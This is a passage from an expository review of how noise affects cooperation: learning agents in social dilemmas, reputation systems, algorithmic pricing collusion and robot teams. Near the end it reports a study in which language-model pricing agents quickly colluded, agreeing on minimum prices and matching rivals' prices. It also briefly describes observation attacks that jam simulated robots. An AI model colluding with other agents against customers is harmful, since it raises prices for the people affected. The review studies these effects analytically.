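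A designer who deploys many copies of one learning program with identical settings creates the equal-rate case, which cannot recover. The designer could easily vary the learning rates, but the result may not transfer directly. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents calculate their gradient exactly, against the whole population, whereas a deployed learner would estimate it from a sample of noisy encounters. The error in that estimate may not be a disadvantage, because in their simulations a small random disturbance to each update also led equal-rate populations to something close to generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of learners with the same disturbance still ended in mutual defection.

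Population size and payoffs matter too. For given payoffs and learning rates, the outcome varied from run to run among 10 agents but was nearly always the same among 1,000. When the benefit of cooperation was too small relative to its cost, none of the tested spreads of learning rates was enough for cooperation.

### When caution makes things worse

A natural response to an unpredictable partner is to train an agent to avoid risk. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that this can destroy the cooperation it is meant to protect. They use the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. In their version, choosing hare earns 2 whatever the partner does, while choosing stag earns 5 if the partner does the same and −5 if not. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even in a single round, and the only obstacle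 is doubt about the partner.

If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag yields $5q - 5(1-q) = 10q - 5$ on average, which exceeds the 2 from hunting hare once $q$ is above 0.70. Suppose a risk-averse agent subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from the value of each option. The payoff from hare doesn't vary, so its value stays at 2. The value of stag falls, and the partner must now hunt stag about 78% of the time before the agent will join. The penalty reduces only the value of cooperating, because cooperation is the risky action in this game.

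Ganguly and colleagues therefore leave the payoffs alone and adjust the learning step. Their method estimates how often the partner hunts stag, written $\hat p$, and multiplies each update for the stag action by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this shrinks the update by up to a fifth, with the largest reduction when the partner is hardest to predict. With $\beta = -1$, it enlarges the update by up to a third. They added the factor to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and trained agents for 3,000 episodes with a partner whose policy changed at random. When they added more noise to the partner's policy, the agent with $\beta = 1$, which they call risk-seeking, hunted stag more than 92% of the time. Ordinary PPO hunted stag about 75% of the time, and the agent with $\beta = -1$, which they call risk-averse, about 10%.

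A second experiment compared five attitudes to risk when 0%, 20% or 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise. At 40%, cooperation fell to about 0.5 among risk-averse agents but stayed above 0.9 among risk-seeking and risk-neutral agents.

Both experiments favour risk-seeking over risk-averse training, but $\beta = 1$ is labelled risk-seeking in the first and risk-averse in the second. The parameter may apply to the learning step in one experiment and to the payoffs in the other, but the paper doesn't explain this. In the second experiment, risk-neutral agents cooperate reliably under heavy noise, although the paper's theory predicts that their cooperation should collapse. The paper also lists a lowered threshold of 0.58 for this game, while its formula gives 0.68.

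It is also unclear whether the cooperative agents in the first experiment earned more. If the partner chooses between stag and hare with equal probability, hunting stag earns 0 on average and hunting hare earns 2, so the agent that gave up on stag had the better policy. A high rate of stag hunting shows that an agent persists through noise, which helps if the partner is a learner that will settle down but lowers the agent's payoff if the partner stays erratic. The argument about variance holds without these experiments, but the size of the effect is not yet established.

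### Two actions, known payoffs and short memories

Every game so far has two actions, and everyone knows which one is cooperation, so a slip just swaps one for the other. But a firm that sets prices or a robot that shares a corridor chooses from a range of actions. A slightly low price or a slightly late turn could be an error, a response to changed conditions, or a small deliberate defection. DBS's rules don't cover actions that are only partly uncooperative.

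The repairs also depend on the payoffs, which the analyses take as given. Forgiving a third of defections is safe when the temptation is 5. If the true temptation is 5.5, an opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation earns $(5.5 + 1)/2 = 3.25$ per round, more than it would get by cooperating. The safe level of forgiveness then falls to 1/6. Win-stay lose-shift is even more sensitive. It is already at its limit at the standard payoffs, so any increase in the temptation makes defection profitable even for a player that doesn't discount the future.

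Most of these models give players a short memory. Tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and Wolfe and Plotkin's agents all use only the previous round. Wolfe and Plotkin note that even a slightly larger set of policies, in which an agent also responds to its own last action, includes extortionate strategies that might disrupt the route to cooperation. Most of the strongest trained strategies in the tournament used more than one round of history. A longer memory gives a player more evidence about whether a defection was an accident, but it also gives an opponent more patterns to exploit.

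Finally, the players here judge only their own opponents, and only from games they played themselves. In larger groups, agents often judge others from games they have watched, and a mistaken judgement can then spread to agents who never met the player concerned.

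## Reputation when witnesses misjudge what they saw

Two agents that meet only once cannot return each other's help, but others who saw the encounter can. In this system, called indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation and earn their own reputation by how they treat others. Each encounter pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor either incurs a cost $c$ to give the recipient a larger benefit $b$, or refuses. Onlookers then use an assessment rule to update the donor's reputation, which later donors use to decide whether to help that agent.

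The table shows three such rules, as given in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024). Each entry is the donor's new reputation.

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

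Under image scoring, an agent's reputation depends only on whether it helped. An agent that refuses to help a known defector damages its own reputation, so it has a reason to help defectors too. Simple standing and stern judging both allow such a refusal without damage to reputation. They differ in that helping a bad agent earns a good reputation under simple standing and a bad one under stern judging. Both belong to the "leading eight", the rules that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found could sustain cooperation when all agents agree on everyone's reputation.

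### How one misreading spreads

Reputations are public if all agents share one record. A wrong entry can then harm the agent it describes, but all agents share the mistake and still agree on whom to help. If reputations are private, each agent keeps its own record of what it thinks it saw. Two agents can then apply the same rule to the same act and reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about the recipient's reputation.

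Suppose 50 agents use stern judging with private records, see every act, and all regard one another as good. B helps someone, but A misreads this as a refusal and records B as bad. Nobody makes any further errors. What happens next depends on who meets whom:

- If B is the next donor, A sees it help a good agent and corrects the record.
- If C helps B, everyone else approves, but A sees C helping a bad agent and records C as bad too.
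- If A is the donor and B the recipient, A refuses. A considers this justified, but all the others see a refusal to help a good agent and record A as bad. They then refuse to help A, and A records each of them as bad in turn.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) derives the probability of each step. With 50 agents, A has a 2% chance per encounter of correcting its opinion of B and a 1.96% chance of condemning a second agent, so the error is almost as likely to spread as to disappear. The population eventually recovers with probability $1 - 1/N$, or 98% for 50 agents. Otherwise it splits permanently, with A on one side and everyone else on the other. Recovery takes $N(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N) - N$ encounters on average, or about 175 for 50 agents.

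Under simple standing, A does not condemn C for helping B, and A considers B good again the next time B helps anyone. This takes about 50 encounters. In the meantime, A may still refuse to help B and temporarily lose its own good reputation, but recovery is certain.

The recovery time matters because errors rarely occur in isolation. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, onlookers saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of what they saw. With 50 agents, each encounter therefore adds more than two new misreadings on average. Under stern judging, these errors accumulate faster than they are corrected, and reputations end up random.

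Murase and Hilbe's equations show why. Let $h$ be the share of opinions that are good, and let $\mu$ be the probability that an onlooker records the opposite of what its rule prescribes. Under stern judging, an onlooker that makes no error approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. If opinions are independent, they agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$, so in the long run

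$$h = (1-\mu)\left[h^2 + (1-h)^2\right] + 2\mu h(1-h).$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $h = 1/2$, however small the error rate. Helping someone then does not improve a donor's reputation, because the half of onlookers who regard the recipient as good approve and the other half disapprove. Under simple standing, an onlooker disapproves only if it regards the recipient as good and the donor does not. With a 2% error rate, the same calculation gives $h = 87.5\%$.

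### Competing with defectors

A rule that recovers quickly can still lose to defectors. Hilbe and colleagues let each of the leading eight compete with agents that always help and agents that always refuse. Players compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others. The higher the other player's payoff, the more likely they were to copy its strategy. Occasionally a player switched to a random strategy instead. The benefit of receiving help was five times the cost of giving it.

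Over the long run, simple-standing players made up only 0.5% of the population, and stern-judging players practically none. Simple standing does badly because it counts refusing to help a bad player as good behaviour. A defector who refuses to help another defector therefore looks good to onlookers who regard the recipient as bad. In a population with equal numbers of simple-standing players, unconditional helpers and defectors, the simple-standing players regarded 31% of the defectors as good.

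Consistent standing was the most successful rule, used by 89% of the population. It also considers the donor's own reputation and, unlike stern judging, expects a bad donor to help a bad recipient. Cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even where this rule was common. The rule always recovers from a single disagreement, but slowly enough for further errors to accumulate.

Murase and Hilbe proved a more general limit. Suppose A must decide whether to help B while C watches. C will judge A's choice by C's own opinion of B. If opinions are statistically independent, A cannot infer C's opinion of B from its own, so it cannot improve its reputation by distinguishing good recipients from bad ones. Its best policy is to help everyone or no one, depending on whether the long-term reward for helping exceeds the cost. No rule that makes help conditional on reputation is then strictly stable. Stable cooperation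 requires C to be sufficiently more likely to regard B as good when A does than it is on average. Shared experience and communication can both create this correlation.

### What errors cost when records are public

With public records, errors make cooperation harder to sustain but don't cause disagreement about reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calculates how large the benefit of cooperation must be to sustain it. It incorporates each kind of error into the rule and the payoffs, then analyses the resulting game as if those errors did not exist.

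Let $R(C)$ and $R(D)$ be the probabilities that a donor has a good reputation after helping or refusing a good recipient. If onlookers mistake a refusal for help with probability $\varepsilon$, the effective rule after a refusal is

$$R^*(D) = (1-\varepsilon)R(D) + \varepsilon R(C),$$

while $R^*(C) = R(C)$. This perception error makes refusing less damaging. Implementation noise changes the payoffs as well. If an attempt to help fails with probability $\mu_e$, then

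$$R^{\ddagger}(C) = (1-\mu_e)R^*(C) + \mu_e R^*(D), \quad b^{\ddagger} = (1-\mu_e)b, \quad c^{\ddagger} = (1-\mu_e)c.$$

The donor saves the cost when its attempt fails, but may lose its reputation.

Under simple standing and stern judging, having a good rather than a bad reputation is worth one extra benefit in the long run. Helping therefore pays if the improvement in the chance of a good reputation, multiplied by $b^{\ddagger}$, exceeds $c^{\ddagger}$. If the public record also receives the wrong entry with probability $\mu$, both rules are stable when

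$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_e)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With all three error rates at 5%, the benefit need only be 1.23 times the cost. In the private simulations, a ratio of 5 was not enough for either rule. The comparison is not exact, because the formula covers only whether an established rule resists rare deviants, while the simulations also test whether it can displace defectors. For stern judging, however, private errors alone explain the failure, because they remove the reward for helping.

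*Exact conditions* suggests that $\varepsilon$ may also reflect defectors who disguise their refusals. But $\varepsilon$ is fixed in the formula, and deliberate deception doesn't cause errors at a fixed rate.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to prevent disagreement about reputations is to keep a shared record, but somebody has to maintain it and everyone has to accept its entries. If an agent's entry is wrong, all the other agents misjudge that agent.

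Gossip can bring private records closer together. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues that Murase and Hilbe analyse, randomly chosen agents repeatedly adopt another agent's opinion of a third. With unlimited gossip, the records become identical. But gossip takes time and messages, and it spreads wrong opinions as readily as right ones. It also has to be truthful. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers cross-checking reports as a safeguard. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) describe earlier simulations in which players could fake reputations. Once outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it and rely only on their own experience.

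Another option is to replace "good" and "bad" with a graded score, so that one misread act lowers a reputation without destroying it. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. But a score that reacts weakly to errors also reacts weakly to real defections. In the continuous model of *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, cooperation requires a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when reputations respond less to behaviour, or when donors respond less to reputations.

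Onlookers can also be lenient. Under a rule called generous scoring, they always approve of help and approve of a refusal with probability

$$1 - \frac{c}{(1-2\mu)b}.$$

If the benefit is five times the cost and 5% of reputation entries are wrong, the formula means forgiving 78% of refusals. Without errors, it gives the same level of forgiveness as the formula for two-player games. At the level the formula gives, helping and refusing earn a donor exactly the same, so defectors are at no disadvantage and can enter the population by chance.

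Costly punishment has the opposite effect. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) lets a donor give up $\alpha$ of its own payoff to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by $\beta$. When records are public and onlookers recognise a refusal with probability $q_p$, stable rules exist if $q_p(b+\beta) > \max(c, \alpha)$. Without punishment, the condition is $q_p b > c$. A harsh enough penalty can therefore make up for undetected refusals. In the most efficient of these rules, everyone keeps a good reputation, so the threat of punishment doesn't lower payoffs, but an agent that wrongly acquires a bad reputation faces a larger loss.

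### Agents that learn from their own rewards

The results so far come from models of imitation or from comparing an established rule with rare deviants. A learning program usually cannot see other agents' rewards or copy their policies. It has to learn the value of a good reputation from its own rewards, which come later and from agents that did not take part in the original encounter.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with public reputations. A central observer assigned the reputations using the stern judging rule, with an error rate of 0.1%. Models of imitation predict 70 to 75% cooperation when the benefit is five times the cost, but at that ratio the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. At a ratio of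 ten, their cooperation rate reached only 40%.

Noise is probably not the main cause. The learners chose at random 10% of the time, so about 5% of their actions were unintended, a rate that hardly matters in the public model above. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium even under a good rule. Early in training, the other agents behave erratically, so a good reputation brings little reward. The learners settle on defection before they can discover the value of a good reputation.

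Two changes helped. When two of the ten agents followed a fixed policy of cooperating only with agents labelled "good", the others learned to do the same. Adding to each agent's reward the payoff it would get from playing against itself raised cooperation to as much as 75%. Some agents then learned to cooperate with those labelled "bad" and defect against those labelled "good". This reversal works just as well if every agent adopts it, but not if the population is divided over what the labels mean.

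In a harder version, the agents also had to learn how to assign reputations, without any direct reward for judging well. With half the population fixed and the extra reward in place, cooperation reached 80%. The learners agreed on image scoring about 75% of the time. Image scoring fares poorly in stability theory, but it has a practical advantage for learners because an agent's reputation depends only on what that agent just did.

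Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trace the delayed reward directly. An agent's action affects the signal that the recipient sends about it, the signal changes the agent's reputation, and the reputation affects how later donors treat it. If $\theta$ are the parameters of the agent's policy, $a$ its action, $\sigma$ the signal and $s$ its reputation, the first part of this chain is

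$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma}\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

The learner fits models of the other agents' rules to their public behaviour, then uses those models to compute how its own parameters affect its later rewards. In a population of conditional cooperators and permanent defectors, it earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, while standard methods learned to give almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once in each role, so that an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation, the learner's score fell to 79%.

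This experiment had one learner among agents with fixed policies, so it shows that a program can learn to fit into a working reputation system. Anastassacos and colleagues studied whether a group of learners can create one. Both experiments made reputations visible to all, and neither tested learners whose private records conflict.

### Learning from partial observations

A learner that misreads reputations is one example of an agent that sees the state of its environment only partly. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, study such learners in general, though not in reputation games. Their agents treat each observation as if it were the true state. To remove the randomness of individual runs, Barfuss and Mann let an agent gather unlimited experience with a fixed policy before each update. The probability $X(o,a)$ of choosing action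 $a$ after observation $o$ then changes according to

$$X_{\text{new}}(o,a) \propto X(o,a)\,e^{\alpha\beta\bar\delta(o,a)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\bar\delta$ is the average gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate, and a higher $\beta$ means less exploration. The average depends on how likely each true state $s$ is after observation $o$, which follows from Bayes' rule:

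$$B(o,s) = \frac{O(s,o)P(s)}{\sum_{s'}O(s',o)P(s')},$$

where $O(s,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$ and $P(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs. The agents themselves don't calculate this.

In one experiment, two agents faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability, and noise could make them mistake one game for the other. A little noise lowered their rewards because they sometimes defected in the stag hunt. Above a critical level of noise, they could learn to cooperate in both games and earn an average of 5 each, more than with perfect observation. Suppose defecting against a cooperator gains 2 in the prisoner's dilemma but loses 4 in the stag hunt. An agent that cannot tell the games apart then loses 1 on average by defecting. The agents could still end up defecting against each other from some starting policies.

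The benefit disappeared when only one agent had noisy observations. Under heavy noise, the agent with noisy observations always cooperated, while its well-informed partner defected in the prisoner's dilemma and earned more than 5. An agent therefore has a reason to keep its partner's observations noisy and its own clear.

Partial observation can also trap a learner in a cycle. In another experiment, a single agent earned 1 for moving between a left and a right state and lost 1 for staying put. With observations no better than a coin toss, an agent that explored enough learned to act at random, which earns 0 on average and is the best it can do without memory. An agent that explored less chose "left" almost every time and got stuck on the left. It then learned that "right" was better, chose it almost every time, and got stuck on the right. Its average reward was close to −1, the worst possible.

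When the agent could also remember its own last action, it learned to alternate within two updates and earned the maximum of 1, even though its observations were still useless. The cycle also depends on the assumption of unlimited experience between updates. The agent collects endless penalties for staying put and only one reward for moving, so the reward has no effect on the average. A program that updates after every few steps would give that reward more weight, and Barfuss and Mann leave open whether it would fall into the same cycle.

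## Pricing algorithms that see rivals only through noisy sales

In the games so far, cooperation benefited everyone affected. Firms also cooperate when they collude, which means keeping prices above the competitive level by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing price cuts. Their customers then pay more, so noise that breaks up collusion would benefit everyone except the firms.

A firm often can't see what its rivals charge, for example when they negotiate discounts in private, so it sees only its own sales. If they drop, demand may be weak, or a rival may have secretly cut its price. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. When demand is weak, a firm may retaliate against a rival that never cut its price, much as a tit-for-tat player retaliates after misreading the other player's action. A firm that does secretly cut its price may also escape retaliation, because its rival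 may blame the market.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Suppose two firms sell the same product at the same unit cost. Each period both set a price, and customers buy from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices are equal. Let $\pi$ be what a monopolist would earn per period. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns $\pi/2$, but a firm that undercuts by a penny earns almost all of $\pi$ that period. If both respond to any undercutting by pricing at cost forever, the firm that undercut earns nothing afterwards. With discount factor $\gamma$, colluding is worth $(\pi/2)/(1-\gamma)$ and undercutting is worth just under $\pi$, so collusion is stable if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2.

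Now let demand collapse to zero with probability $a$ in each period. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether demand collapsed or its rival undercut it. Two sets of lecture slides, Nilssen's *Dynamic oligopoly theory* and Ellison's *Dynamic Competition*, work through this case. It simplifies the model that Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) uses to explain price wars.

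The firm cannot simply ignore a period without sales. As Ellison points out, if it kept charging the monopoly price however long it sold nothing, its rival could undercut it every period without consequences. Suppose instead that both firms charge cost forever as soon as either sells nothing. The value $V$ of colluding is then

$$V = (1-a)\left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \gamma V\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{(1-a)\,\pi/2}{1-(1-a)\gamma}.$$

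A cheat earns $(1-a)\pi$ on average in the first period and nothing after that. Colluding is at least as good if

$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{2(1-a)}.$$

With a 20% chance of collapse, the firms need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to collude, compared with 0.5 without noise. At 40% they need 0.83, and at 50% or more, collusion is impossible.

Permanent punishment deters cheating best, but it is expensive. If $a = 0.2$, demand collapses for the first time after about five periods on average, and two honest firms then earn nothing for the rest of the game. Nilssen therefore looks for the shortest price war that still deters cheating. If the firms charge cost for $T$ periods and then return to the monopoly price, the condition becomes

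$$2\gamma(1-a) - (1-2a)\gamma^{T+1} \ge 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $a = 0.2$, a two-period price war is enough to sustain collusion. Collusion is then worth $2.98\pi$ to each firm, compared with $1.43\pi$ under permanent punishment and $4\pi$ if the firms never needed price wars.

In Green and Porter's original model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also depends on a random demand shock. They start a price war whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance exactly, so no firm cheats. The firms know that a low price must therefore come from weak demand, but they still start a price war because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars don't show that a cartel is failing, since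 a working cartel has them too.

Such a scheme requires the firms to agree on a trigger price and the length of a price war. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that the firms had done so explicitly. Learning programs might find a similar scheme by trial and error, without any agreement.

### Q-learners that see each other's prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) began with a market without noise. Two Q-learners sold slightly different products and chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each remembered both prices from the previous period, so its table had $15 \times 15 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ entries. The learners chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A run ended once neither learner's best price in any situation had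 changed for 100,000 periods. Each experiment had 1,000 runs.

Profit gain is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would. The learners' gain was 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the learners may have failed to discover that a price cut pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one learner to cut its price for a single period after training. The other learner then cut its price too, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the learners cared too little about future profits for punishment to deter them, their profit gain fell to 16%. Both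 results suggest that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

The study also included random changes in demand. Small shocks lowered the profit gain from 85% to 80%, and larger ones to 70%. But the learners could still see each other's prices, so they had no reason to mistake weak demand for cheating.

### Q-learners that see only the market price

The same team's second study, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), removed this information by adapting Green and Porter's market for two Q-learners. Each chose one of 15 output levels between 70 and 105 units. The price was either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus total output. Production cost nothing. Two competing firms would each produce 100 units and earn 10,000 on average, while two colluding firms would each produce 75 and earn 11,250.

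The learners remembered only the last market price. If a firm produced 75 units and the price was 140, its rival may have produced 75 while demand was weak, or 95 while demand was strong. About a third of the possible prices were ambiguous in this way.

After training, the profit gain was 76%. The learners produced more when the last price was low, whether a rival or the market had caused it, and the lower the price, the more they produced. The increase was small enough for the price to rise again, so the next response was milder and the price war faded out. The learners could not use Green and Porter's price wars of fixed length, because a learner that remembers one period cannot count how long a war has lasted.

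A simplified example shows how this can work. Two firms face fixed demand, with the price equal to 300 minus their total output. Each produces 80 units if the last price was 140, plus 0.45 units for every unit by which the price fell short of 140. If one firm cheats by expanding to 95 units, the price drops to 125. Both firms then produce 86.75 units, the price rises to 126.5, and the shortfall keeps shrinking by a tenth per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cheating firm gains 675 at first but loses about 1,260 in later periods. If the firms added only 0.3 units per unit of shortfall, the price would recover faster, but the cheating firm would lose only about 260 later, so cheating would be profitable. If they added 0.5 units or more, the price would never recover.

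Calzolari and colleagues compared the learners with others that could see past outputs:

| What the learners see | Constant demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand between 250 and 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Past market price only | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With constant demand, the price reveals total output, and the learners that saw only the price did better than those that saw outputs. This may be because their table had only 555 entries, so they could try each one more often. Random demand of 290 or 310 lowered their gain by 13.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for learners that saw outputs. The difference of 8.9 points measures the effect of imperfect monitoring. The same calculation gives about 18 points for the larger shocks, but the learners in the last column could also choose from a wider range of outputs. With that wider range,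 learners that saw only the price gained about 80% under the small shocks and 72% under the large ones.

Imperfect monitoring made collusion less profitable but did not prevent it. This matters for regulators, who might consider hiding rivals' prices or outputs as a remedy. The result also held with more competitors. The gain was 73% with three firms and 67% with four. A longer memory didn't help the learners. Their gain was 76% when they remembered two periods and 65% with three, probably because the larger tables made learning harder.

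A change of opponent disrupted collusion more. When Calzolari and colleagues paired trained learners with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 75% to about 40%, then rose back above 60% within a few thousand periods. Each pair had developed its own way of coordinating, so a firm that trains its program against a copy in a simulator cannot count on it to collude immediately with a rival's program.

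### When firms can see demand

Many firms forecast demand before they set prices. A forecast makes a rival's behaviour easier to interpret, but it also shows when undercutting is most profitable. A firm that undercuts during a boom captures a larger market than usual, while the later punishment costs it no more than at any other time.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studies two Q-learners that sell identical products. Before choosing a price, each sees the other's past prices and a perfect forecast of whether demand will be weak or strong. A monopolist would charge 3 when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong.

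With a discount factor of 0.96, the learners charged the same price under weak and strong demand in about half of all runs. This price averaged 2.66 and earned them 81% of the monopoly profit. The smallest possible price cut was profitable in 17% of tests when demand was weak and 31% when it was strong, so punishment usually deterred it.

With a discount factor of 0.76, about half of the runs ended with lower prices in booms. The average price was 1.05 when demand was strong and 2.11 when it was weak, and the firms earned 40% of the monopoly profit. Theory predicts lower prices in booms because they make undercutting less tempting. But forced price cuts were profitable about 55% of the time in these runs, so the threat of punishment cannot fully explain why prices stayed above the competitive level.

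Ye then let only one firm see demand. The table gives each firm's average profit under the most common pricing pattern.

| Who sees current demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| One firm | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither firm | 7.02 | 3.63 |

When only one firm saw demand, profits were 4.2% lower for patient learners and 43.2% lower for less patient ones than when both saw it. The informed firm had a reason to lower its price during a boom, but its rival couldn't tell this from cheating and retaliated. Both ended up charging low prices all the time, and the informed firm earned the same as its rival despite its forecast.

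The learners did best when neither saw demand. Ellison mentions a theoretical result by Sugaya and Wolitzky that may help explain this. They found that cartels can benefit from poor information because it hides the best opportunities to cheat. A regulator that wanted to disrupt this market would therefore do better to let one firm see demand than to let neither see it. However, few real markets are likely to be this simple, and the pricing patterns depended on what the learners could remember. When they could also remember whether demand had been strong in the previous period, 57% of runs ended with higher prices in booms.

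### Sellers that ignore their rivals

A seller might not track its rivals' prices, because collecting them is costly or because its software estimates demand only from its own past prices and sales. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) studied such "oblivious" sellers competing under random demand. In each period, a seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, calculates the price that would maximise its revenue, and varies that price slightly at random to keep learning.

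In one of their examples, a seller's average sales are

$$2.5 - p_{\text{own}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{rival}}.$$

The competitive price is 1.56, and the collusive price, which maximises the sellers' joint revenue, is 2.08. A seller that raises its own price by 1 loses one unit of sales. If its rival always raised its price by the same amount at the same time, the seller would regain 0.4 units and lose only 0.6. Customers would then seem less sensitive to price than they are, so the seller would charge too much. Both sellers would settle at 1.56 if their prices moved independently, but at 2.08 if their prices always moved together. They would reach 2.08 without punishing each other or even knowing the other existed.

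How closely the prices move together depends partly on chance. Wu and Zeevi found that when both sellers reduced their price experiments at similar rates, identical settings could lead to competitive prices, nearly collusive prices or something in between. Most runs ended above the competitive price. If a seller stops varying its price too early, random demand shocks from its early experiments permanently distort its estimates.

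These high prices were fragile. If one seller experimented much more than the others, its estimates became accurate and prices clustered near the competitive level. The others generally still earned less than they would have by responding optimally to their rivals' prices. Every seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rivals. If they all keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge on the competitive level and each seller keeps bearing the cost of its experiments.

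Sellers that included rivals' prices in their estimates earned more than those that ignored them. If sellers can choose between the two methods, the only equilibrium is for all of them to track rivals' prices, and prices then become competitive. This is compatible with the experiments with Q-learners, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers maximise revenue for the next period only. Even the informed ones set prices without considering whether rivals will later punish a price cut. Wu and Zeevi's result shows that ignoring rivals doesn't reliably lead to high prices, but it leaves open what far-sighted sellers would do.

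### How much the simulations say about real markets

Economists disagree about how far the Q-learning results depend on the algorithm, including which estimates it updates. An asynchronous learner, such as ordinary Q-learning, updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. A synchronous learner also updates its estimates for other prices by calculating what they would have earned, so it can identify a profitable price cut without trying it. In 2021, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the two kinds of learner could end up with very different prices.

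Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the asynchronous learners in that study explored mechanically, whereas those in earlier studies explored at random, and that asynchronous learners do learn to collude when they explore at random. The distinction matters because a learner that charges too much only because it has experimented too little forgoes profit, which gives its owner a reason to replace it. If the learner has instead correctly learned that its rival will retaliate, it has nothing to gain from cutting its price.

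Slow learning is another difficulty. In the noiseless market, learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods, and 850,000 on average with one middling choice of settings. That would be more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices begin to rise well before learning is complete, and firms can train their programs in advance, but the experiment with new opponents shows that some of the learning has to happen in the real market. A rival may also exploit a program while it learns, a possibility that Calvano and colleagues left for future study.

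There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. They rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon products, which found that over a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. But automated pricing can be as simple as a rule to stay a cent below the cheapest competitor.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Ye cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that the spread of algorithmic pricing significantly raised the stations' profit margins. This suggests that pricing software can weaken competition outside the laboratory, but the higher margins do not show how. The software might punish price cuts, or it might overestimate how much customers will pay, as Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers do.

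Language models don't need such long training to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game between three to eight language-model agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

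This weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn, at least for agents that start with knowledge of price wars. Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. Firms that use different models might find it harder to coordinate. Anthropic did not report a test in which one agent was forced to cut its price, so it is unclear whether the agents without a private channel would have punished an agent that undercut them or were just copying the prices they saw. These agents could also see every price on a public board, so testing whether they could sustain high prices if they saw only their own fluctuating sales would require a different experiment.

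## Robot, traffic and power-grid teams with disturbed sensors and actions

The members of a robot team share one reward, so unlike the pricing programs of rival firms, they need no threat of punishment to cooperate. The team can still be fragile, because each member assumes the others will do their part. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to cross a small grid without colliding. When their observations were correct, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 2.5% under the most damaging observation attack. A misled robot would block a neighbour, which then had to wait, until the whole team jammed.

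### Eighteen tasks and 13 disturbances

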